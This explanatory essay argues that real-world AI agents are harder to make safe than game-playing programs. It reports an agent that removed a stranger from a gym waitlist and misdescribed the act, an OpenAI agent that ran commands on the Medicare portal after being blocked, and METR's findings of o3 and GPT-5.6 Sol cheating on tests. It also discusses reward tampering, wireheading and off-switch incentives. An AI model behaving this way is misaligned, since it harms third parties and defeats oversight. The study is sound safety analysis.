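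Checking whole sequences instead of single steps would catch this, but the number of possibilities becomes very large again. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of ten actions. AlphaZero's play also depends on sequences, since its sacrifices bring an advantage only many moves later, but even its longest sequences affect only the board.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) say that making an agent safe differs from making a chatbot safe, partly because an agent changes files, databases and online services, and these changes affect its later reasoning. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in changing environments, on tasks with a median of 97 tool calls. They argue that a series of individually harmless actions can lead to failure. An adversary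 deliberately changed the environment in their tests, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen by accident.

An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, made a similar point in July 2026 about an agent that had found a vulnerability, obtained credentials and moved through several computer systems. The expert said the danger developed over the whole sequence, so a single output or test score could not have captured it, and that changing the agent's tools, access, time or safeguards might lead to very different behaviour.

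### The gym's waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who asked an AI assistant to book him into a morning class at his gym. He was using OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an AI model carry out tasks online, with one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Information Age's *ai agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant got around the gym's limits and reserved classes months in advance.

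Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the assistant could move him up. It removed the person at the top of the list and told Andrew that he was now third. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* reports that the assistant described the removal as part of testing its capabilities. When Andrew asked it to undo the change, it replied that it could not add the person back.

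Andrew had only asked whether something was possible. AlphaZero can check whether a chess move is possible by trying it on an internal copy of the board. The assistant had no copy of the booking system, so its test took away a real person's place.

Andrew could hardly have forbidden the assistant to use this option, since nobody involved seems to have known about it. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* explains that the website showed members limits that the underlying system did not enforce. The system also did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. The assistant sent its requests through the system's application programming interface (API), which other programs use to exchange data with it. Anyone who looked only at the website would have underestimated what a customer could do.

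Afterwards, Andrew had the assistant write to the software supplier about the flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency responsible for cyber security, published advice the day after the ABC report. ASD (2026) relates the case to specification gaming and recommends that people use agents only for low-risk tasks and review what the agents do. IBTimes UK found no report of charges. Three offences in Australia's Criminal Code might cover such conduct, but each requires proof that the person knew the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew had only asked about a place in a class.

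Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the case as Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but the evidence is fairly thin. The account comes from Andrew and his messages with the assistant. Many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. The software supplier told the ABC that it did not discuss specific security matters. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do such things. He also noted that nobody had said which Claude model Andrew was using.

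### The Medicare statistics portal

There is much better evidence for a case from June 2026, because OpenAI has confirmed it and the Australian government has published almost 100 pages of correspondence about it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a web portal where researchers can look up aggregate statistics. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the task was part of an internal evaluation of the agent's capabilities.

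According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States).

The portal blocked some of the agent's requests for information. The agent then found that it could run commands on the server by submitting them through the public reporting page, without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or deleted any data.

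Services Australia had tried to keep users out of these files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no". But those blocks didn't cover the route the agent found, and Services Australia didn't confirm the weakness until September, after OpenAI had described it. If staff from both organisations had met on 17 June to list everything a research agent could do on the portal, they would almost certainly have left out this route. OpenAI later said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

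Nobody noticed the breach for nearly two months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs in training and evaluation. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later.

The government announced the breach on 24 September and set up a taskforce. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names on an old system. In November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including a requirement for AI companies to report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. He also announced a regulator that could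 impose significant penalties, and said the government would introduce legislation in 2027.

### Checking kinds of action instead of single actions

A sceptic can reply that safety doesn't require a complete list. A bank can refuse any payment above a limit without listing every payment a customer might make. An agent's operator can likewise block large payments, emails to people outside the company, or changes to files outside one folder. Permission lists and isolated computers use the same idea. This objection corrects a careless version of the argument, because people can limit an agent's options even if they cannot list them.

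Such a rule works well only if the person or program applying it can recognise the actions it covers. It is easy to check the amount of a payment or the address on an email, but harder to tell whether an action deceives someone or exceeds what a website's owner would allow. Cancelling a booking is normal for a booking assistant, so a rule that allowed cancellations would have allowed the one at Andrew's gym. A rule against cancelling other people's bookings would have prevented it, but only if someone had thought of the possibility. A general rule against unauthorised access should cover both Australian cases. But to apply it at the gym, a checker would have had to know what the owners wanted, because their software accepted the request.

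Li and colleagues run into the same problem when they sort the risks of agents into ten categories, such as direct misuse, tool misuse and loss of human control. An agent might gain permissions it should not have because it made a mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in a web page. They classify such a case by its cause because the action would look the same either way, so a checker who sees only the action may be unable to tell which category it belongs to.

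They also ran twelve models on four safety tests, covering three of the ten categories, to see whether the tests ranked the models similarly. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94 per cent of the time. Four tests are not many, and tests of different risks should disagree somewhat. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a model that does well in one category will do well in another, including categories nobody has thought to test.

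Other evidence favours the sceptic. According to an April note from ASD (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had identified 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release, but stressed that none belonged to a new class. The flaws in the two Australian systems were also of familiar kinds. Security engineers have known for decades that a system should check who is making a request and shouldn't run instructions from strangers. They can prepare for these kinds of flaw without knowing where the next one is.

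Rules about categories work best when every route to a harm passes through a point that someone controls. If an agent can spend money only with one card, a limit on that card restricts its spending whatever it plans to buy. No such point exists for everything an agent might cause through the open web. A series of permitted steps can also get past rules that apply to one action at a time. Everything the shop's agent did with the customer records fell into a category its owner had approved.

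### Options and skill

Another objection is that an agent's skill limits its options, since an agent can't use a flaw it cannot find. ASD's April note gives this some support. It reports that a frontier model often failed to make progress in more complex environments, such as networks divided into segments, and needed further human guidance. ASD concludes that existing defences still hinder attacks that use AI, if organisations set them up properly.

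An agent's skill limits what it can do at a given time, but how much skill it needs depends on the weakest system it can reach. Exploiting the gym's flaw seems to have required little skill. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had not created the vulnerability and "simply found it faster than a human ever would". The Medicare portal was also dated. To predict an agent's options, its operator would need to know about such weaknesses in other people's systems as well as the agent's abilities.

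Those abilities are hard to know in advance. If TechRadar's account is right, OpenAI was running the Medicare agent to find out what it could do, so the company could not have used the results to decide beforehand what to exclude. Agents also cause some harm through lack of skill. Li and colleagues write that when agents carry out a reasonable plan, they most often fail by giving a tool the wrong details, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer.

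An agent's skill can also change while its permissions stay the same. Suppose a gym member who uses a weak model to book classes switches to a stronger one. The new model has the same tools, but it may find uses for them that the old one missed. If Steinberger is right about the latest models, it may also be more likely to refuse to exploit a flaw it finds. The member therefore cannot tell from the list of tools whether the new model is safer.

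## Why a real objective is harder to state than a rule for winning

The owner of the online shop cannot list everything the agent might do. This matters more because the agent chooses according to an objective that leaves out some things the owner cares about, so it may not choose what the owner would have chosen. Designers of chess programs avoid this problem because the rules define a win and nothing else on the board matters.

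### Russell's criticism of the standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the *standard model*. People define an objective, and the machine works out how to achieve it. For example, people give a navigation program a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as driving time, and it finds the best route. AlphaZero fits this model almost perfectly.

Russell thinks the standard model is a mistake outside artificial settings such as a simulated Go board. He argues that in the real world, people are very unlikely to state their objectives completely enough to ensure that a more capable machine pursuing them will benefit people. One of his examples is a program that recommends medical treatments. The preferences that matter belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows them all at the start of a case. One patient might accept a risky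 operation for the chance to walk at a daughter's wedding, while another might refuse it for fear of missing the wedding. A program that maximised expected years of life would make the same recommendation to both.

He accepts that the standard model is adequate if people can state everything they care about "within the machine's scope of action". Chess meets this condition. AlphaZero's objective leaves out the electricity bill, the opponent's health and everything else beyond the board, but this does no harm because no chess move affects those things. If a player could bribe the referee or drug her opponent's coffee, the same objective would leave out nearly everything that matters. An objective can therefore become incomplete without anyone rewriting it. For example, the shop's owner could give the agent a sensible instruction, then make it inadequate by later giving the agent a payment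 card.

### How the final result corrects a chess program

Traditional piece values, such as 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen, are only a rough guide to who will win, but the final result shows when they were misleading. AlphaZero's training also uses the final result, *z*, to correct the program's estimate, *v*. Suppose the program is a rook ahead, estimates *v* = 0.8, and loses. The result is *z* = −1, so the first term of its training loss is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, compared with 0.04 if it had won. Training then lowers the estimate for similar positions.

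This works only while the rough measure remains a means to the result. Suppose a designer instead gives the program 1 point for a win and 0.05 points for every move on which it is a queen ahead. The program can then earn 2.5 points by staying a queen ahead and shuffling its pieces for 50 moves, more than it would get for immediate checkmate.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a general version of this mistake. In its main example, an agent can stay at an instrumental goal or move on to the real one, which gives a large reward *M* but is followed by a very long wait. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there, because it can collect an average of *M*/20 per step, more than it would average by pursuing the real goal.

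The shop's agent has no equivalent of *z*. The owner can count sales every day, but no final result at the end of the year shows whether the agent did what the owner wanted. The owner might notice in March that customers have stopped coming back, and would then have to work out which of thousands of decisions had driven them away.

### The CoastRunners boat

A game can fail in the same way if its score is only a proxy. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of the race, and had included the game in an internal test of how well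 agents learn racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average, the agent scored 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

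DeepMind (2020) treats this as a failure of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent some rewards on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". To build such rewards, a designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), for example the fraction of the course the boat has completed. Ignoring discounting, the agent's extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

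F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a boat gains reward for moving forward along the track and loses it for moving back, circling earns nothing because the boat ends where it began. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared, so the boat could score from them again on every lap. Rewarding progress is a simple remedy in a race, where distance along the track is an obvious measure. It is much less obvious what number a designer should give to each state of a shop.

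The fires and collisions did no damage outside the game because the agent could only steer a simulated boat, and each new run began with an undamaged one. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but warned that imperfect proxies could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere. The score in CoastRunners was an incomplete measure of racing, but the closed environment limited the harm this flaw could cause.

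Clark and Amodei suggested that an agent could learn from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. It could also learn common sense from many similar games. But they warned that if those games gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might treat leaving the road as unimportant in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

### When an omission can cost more than the proxy gains

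In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when it is harmful to optimise an objective that leaves something out. They describe a state *s* of the world by *L* attributes, and a person's utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, which they express as C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

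The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

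This need not be a disaster, since a floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it is a disaster. First, for every level of utility *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a *compact* set, which here means that the set includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction must reach a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and the lower the level *u*, the lower that floor must be. Under these conditions, the robot eventually drives utility down to *u*, however low *u* is, whichever attributes the proxy counts and whatever method the robot uses.

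Suppose the shop has a budget of 10 to divide between *a*, spent on winning new orders, and *b*, spent on looking after existing customers. The true value to the owner is ln a + ln b, so each additional unit of either is worth less than the one before. The agent's objective depends only on *a*.

| *a* (counted) | *b* (left out) | True value, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
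| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.91 |

If the shop starts in the first row, the agent initially helps the owner. Moving a small amount from *b* to *a* changes the true value by about 1/a − 1/b per unit, which is positive as long as *a* is smaller than *b*. Once *a* exceeds *b*, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.1 per cent and the true value drops by 4.6. An agent too weak to get beyond *a* = 9 and *b* = 1 leaves the owner no worse off than at the start, but a stronger agent with the same objective could ruin the shop.

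Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. In their simulation, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. The same eventually happened with every other pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

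### Conditions that may fail in practice

The loss is unlimited only if an omitted feature can fall far enough. If the law required the shop to spend at least 1 on existing customers, the true value could never drop below 2.20. The loss also depends on the shape of the owner's preferences. If the true value were a + b, every split of the budget would have a value of 10, and leaving *b* out would do no harm. The compactness condition rules out this case.

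The features people care about may also support one another. In the model, improving one attribute never makes another easier to improve, but a real shop that neglects its customers will probably lose sales. The shop's agent therefore has some reason to treat customers well, even though its objective includes only sales. This protects customers only from harms they notice and can punish. It would do little to protect their privacy if the agent secretly sold their records.

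The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimising a fixed proxy for as long as it can, but real agents stop when the task ends, and their owners change the instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the proxy can make the robot useful again, if it doesn't waste resources and alters the world slowly enough for people to react. In the example, the owner could switch the proxy from *a* to *b* once the split is even. The owner would have to notice in time, and the robot would have to allow the change, which is part of the off-switch problem.

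One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 paper summarised its theorem as roughly that an optimal agent will perform arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. That summary is fair but leaves out the most useful part of the proof. A bad region could exist without any agent going there, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under their conditions every incomplete proxy leads an optimal agent there, so choosing a better subset of features does not avoid the problem. The NeurIPS meta-review, which weighs the individual reviews, recorded doubts about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

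*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* reaches a related conclusion without assuming a budget. It defines a proxy as unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy's expected score while lowering the true one. If the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random with set probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when it gives every outcome the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. Restricting what an agent can do may therefore make a simple objective safe, although the result shows only what is possible, not how often an agent will find a harmful policy.

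### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no knowledge of races, today's language models can explain what a race is for. A model told to increase a shop's sales can also describe what the owner would object to. Such a model might therefore be able to fill in what an instruction leaves out, in which case nobody would need to write a complete objective any more.

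The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an earlier form of this objection, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society for the sake of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replies that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but they will not affect its choices if people left them out of its objective. In Omohundro's formula for expected utility, knowledge improves P(o | a), the forecast of what an action will lead to, but does not change U(o), which represents what the agent counts as good.

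Russell's reply shows that, in principle, an AI system can understand what people mean and still not do it. But nobody writes out a utility function for a language model, and developers train these models to follow instructions as people mean them. Researchers have to measure how often a model understands an instruction and still acts against what the person intended.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) has some of the clearest evidence. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and in roughly 30 per cent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those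 tasks may also be harder and the surrounding software was different.

For RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. For HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs and people checked them. To test the search for high scores and the model's flags, METR also applied both to runs by an older version of Claude. Both found the same two cases, but the search missed two others and the model missed one. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher.

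In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time. When METR asked o3 10 times whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably claimed that its actions did fit the user's intention.

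METR then added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs where the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. METR acknowledges that this scenario was contrived and that o3 could probably tell. The model may also have treated the tasks as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

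People who took the same tests were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Even so, ignorance of what the user wanted cannot explain o3's behaviour on the tasks where it answered correctly about its own plan. The model receives no reward from METR's tests, so METR suspects that it learned to cheat in training, where cheating can earn a high reward.

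### Measurements from 2026

In more recent models, instructions not to cheat can help, though not reliably. *Reward Hacking* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated in 37.5 per cent of cases, and in 20.0 per cent when told not to. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 per cent. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, such an instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent. These rates probably overstate how often the models would cheat on ordinary work, because an impossible problem has no honest solution.

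METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication. METR was trying to measure how long a task, in human working hours, the model could complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does.

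The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the result was over 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success, and that METR considered neither figure reliable. METR had itself run into the problem of proxies, because passing a test only stands in for being able to do the work. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

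METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for the study. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers rated incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and how much it had done to avoid detection. They concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. They knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The incidents came from public documents, companies' private reports and METR's own tests, so they aren't a random sample of what agents do at work.

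### What better understanding leaves unsolved

A developer could have a second model check the first for cheating and penalise it when caught. METR warned in 2025 that this might teach the first model to cheat in ways the checker misses. The checker's verdict is another proxy, so a model can improve its score by hiding its cheating better as well as by working honestly. METR suggested instead using the checker to find faults in the scoring and then fixing them, which is harder but does not reward concealment. It also considered most of the cheating it had seen benign, because o3 described its methods openly and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways.

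A model also cannot infer a preference that nobody has formed, however good its understanding. The shop's owner may never have considered how much profit to give up for a good reputation, or whether to keep a loyal supplier who charges more. A model can guess what most owners would say, but asking the owner would often be better. Russell proposes designing machines to pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and to learn about them from what people say and do.

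Learning people's preferences from their behavior is difficult too. Preferences change, and a machine might influence them so that they become easier to satisfy. People also make mistakes. Russell points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that someone who lost a game of chess had wanted to lose.

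## When the off switch and the score lie within the agent's reach

An incomplete objective does less damage if people can stop the agent in time and the agent can raise its score only by improving what the score is meant to measure. A chess program meets both conditions, because no chess move can affect the power supply or the code that records the result. An agent that acts in the world, such as the one working for the online shop, may meet neither condition.

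### A player outside the game and an agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything around her, and her decisions are events in that world like any others.

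"Embedded Agency" calls agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. An embedded agent has no clearly defined channels for input and output. It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of that environment. It can reason about and improve itself, and its parts can change or break like any other object.

The shop's agent is in Emmy's position. Its computer, its off switch, the owner who supervises it and the software that scores it are all part of its environment. It could edit the schedule that shuts it down at night, send the owner a reassuring report, or change the sales figure, all with the same kinds of commands and messages it uses throughout the day.

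AlphaZero also runs on a physical computer with a plug, so it is literally as embedded as Emmy. But its engineers connected its output only to a simulated board, so it is in Alexei's position whenever it chooses a move. That limited connection provides the protection, not the goal of winning. Palisade's models had the same goal but also had a command line, which o1-preview used to rewrite the board.

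Most theories of rational choice describe Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant's main example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so a world that contains AIXI is not among the worlds it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same problem arises if the environment contains a second AIXI.

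According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI treats its way of choosing actions as fixed, whatever happens in the environment, so it cannot represent the possibility that someone rewrites its program. But its reward comes from the environment, so it could still learn that some actions change the reward directly. An agent could therefore tamper with its score even if it were completely wrong about its off switch.

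Agents that do represent themselves run into other difficulties. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and can predict from its own program that it will take the $10. To calculate the expected value of taking the $5, it has to divide by the probability that it does so, which is zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the consequences of its choices. With enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10, it will earn nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic a false statement implies anything. The example shows a gap in the theory of how an agent should reason about its own actions, but it is not evidence that real agents will tamper with anything.

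### An AlphaGo that knows about more than the board

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) considers what might happen if a game-playing program understood its situation. He starts with experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains. They kept pressing it, without stopping to eat or drink, until they collapsed. Researchers call this *wireheading*, and in AI the word covers any case where a system takes control of its own reward signal.

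Russell says AlphaGo cannot do this because its designers enforced an artificial separation between the program and its environment, and because the program is "not very intelligent". Its model of the world includes the 361 points on the board, but not the computer it runs on or the code that determines the winner.

Russell then imagines AlphaGo++, a version with something closer to human intelligence. It plays against near-copies of itself, so it wins only about half its training games however good it becomes. It would consider that the world might extend beyond the board, because the board alone leaves too much unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from. By experimenting, it would work out that it runs on a computer and that other beings probably built it. It would arrange stones in patterns to see if anyone could interpret them, develop these into a language, and persuade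 its readers to reprogram its reward so that it always received +1. Russell considers this outcome inevitable for a sufficiently capable system designed to maximise its reward signal.

"Inevitable" seems too strong. The stones can carry a message only if someone looks at them, and nobody watches most of the millions of games in a training run. Board positions may also contain too little evidence about the outside world for any learner to infer that a computer and its builders exist. But AlphaGo++ does have one possible way to influence its reward that its designers could easily overlook. No move changes the reward directly, but a person who reads the board could change it in response. Language-model agents would not need to invent a code to do this, because they already write to people in ordinary language.

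Russell is mainly concerned about systems that people reward for good behaviour. He argues that such a system would eventually learn to control the people who give the rewards. In his account, reinforcement learning works well as long as the reward comes from a process that the system can never modify.

### The argument that an advanced agent would intervene in its reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a more general argument about an agent that learns its goal from rewards and plans in an unfamiliar environment. People send a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

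Suppose the shop's scoring software reads the database each evening and sends the agent a reward equal to the day's recorded sales. The agent could hypothesise that the reward depends on actual sales, or that it depends on the number in the database. While the records are accurate, both hypotheses predict the same reward every day. Under Bayes' rule, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if they give it different probabilities, so a year of accurate records would leave the odds between these two unchanged. The database hypothesis is the true one, because the software calculates the reward from the recorded number.

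The argument holds only if the agent thinks of the database hypothesis. A weak agent may not, but one that can read the scoring software probably will. The agent must also not start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. The designers could try to build in such a bias, but they would need a way to check that they had succeeded.

The agent must also find it worthwhile to test the two hypotheses. Suppose it earns 10 a day from honest trading, or 3,650 over a year, and the software accepts daily figures of up to 100. It could enter a false figure of 100 for one day and see what reward arrives. If only real sales count, the test costs it at most one day's reward, leaving 3,640. If the database entry counts, it can collect 100 every day, or 36,500. An agent that gives the database hypothesis a probability of just 10 per cent can expect

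0.9 × 3,640 + 0.1 × 36,500 = 6,926

from running the test, compared with 3,650 from trading honestly. Even a probability of one in 3,000 would justify it.

This calculation leaves out the owner. If the owner checked the figures every evening and shut the agent down after any false entry, the agent would earn at most 100 from the test and nothing for the rest of the year. The argument therefore also assumes that some available action can change the reward and that the agent can get past anyone who tries to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the first assumption fails for an AI with only restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available.

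Regarding the assumption about people, Towards AI explains that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game, and compares this to playing Go against AlphaGo. The comparison is loose because Go players start on equal terms, whereas an agent's overseers may control its electricity, permissions and copies from the beginning. They can try to make the game unwinnable for the agent.

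Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, wrote in The Decoder that humanity would probably not survive if people deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. That conclusion requires all of these assumptions to hold for an extremely capable agent, while the claim that an agent might edit a sales record that nobody checks requires much less.

The incentive can also disappear if the outside world has no effect on the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that learns with help from a human mentor, relies on the mentor less and less, and earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They show that the agent eventually learns that intervening in the outside world does not affect its reward, so it has no incentive to try. This result depends on a formal assumption, which they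 tested empirically, and on a design that prevents outside interventions from affecting the reward.

### Whether trained systems seek reward at all

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejects a premise of the argument. He argues that training a system with rewards does not in itself make the system want reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza, for example, would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward without eating it.

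His objection is easiest to see in REINFORCE, a simple training method. After the system takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward R, the method changes the system's parameters θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the system assigns to the action, ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The reward acts only as a multiplier. A large positive reward makes the system more likely to repeat the action, whether or not anything inside the system represents the reward. If the shop's agent never edits the database during training, no reward follows an edit, so training never strengthens the tendency to make one.

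In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust the system's choices directly, without requiring it to predict the results of its actions. These include PPO, which developers have used to train language models. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that predicts its rewards and plans to increase them, so Turner's objection does not refute their argument, but it casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such agents.

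Researchers disagree about how widely the objection applies. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward, and it asks for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Knowing the type of algorithm may not be enough to tell whether a system pursues reward, because a system trained by simple reinforcement could still learn to plan for reward, and one that plans could learn to pursue something else.

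Turner's objection is also weaker if tampering occurs during training. If a system once earns a high reward by altering its score, REINFORCE will strengthen that action just as it would an honest one. METR suspected that o3 had learned to cheat in this way. The system might then tamper with scores without having any concept of reward. The shop's owner would get false figures either way, but the remedy would differ. Removing opportunities to cheat from training should help with a learned habit, whereas a system that plans for reward could still look for new ways to get it.

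### The off-switch game

Russell proposes changing the machine's objective. In slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) describes a reward signal as "a human action that provides information about the true reward". A machine whose objective was the true reward would have no reason to take over the signal, because it would lose this information and gain nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that a machine's uncertainty about people's objectives is crucial to building AI that is provably beneficial to them.

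A machine that is uncertain in this way can also have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with a model called the off-switch game. A robot has a plan that would be worth U to a person, but does not know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot cares only about the person's benefit. If the person knows U and stops the plan exactly when U is negative, letting the person decide is worth

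E[max(U, 0)]

where E stands for the expected value. This is never less than the value of carrying out the plan regardless, E[U], or of switching off.

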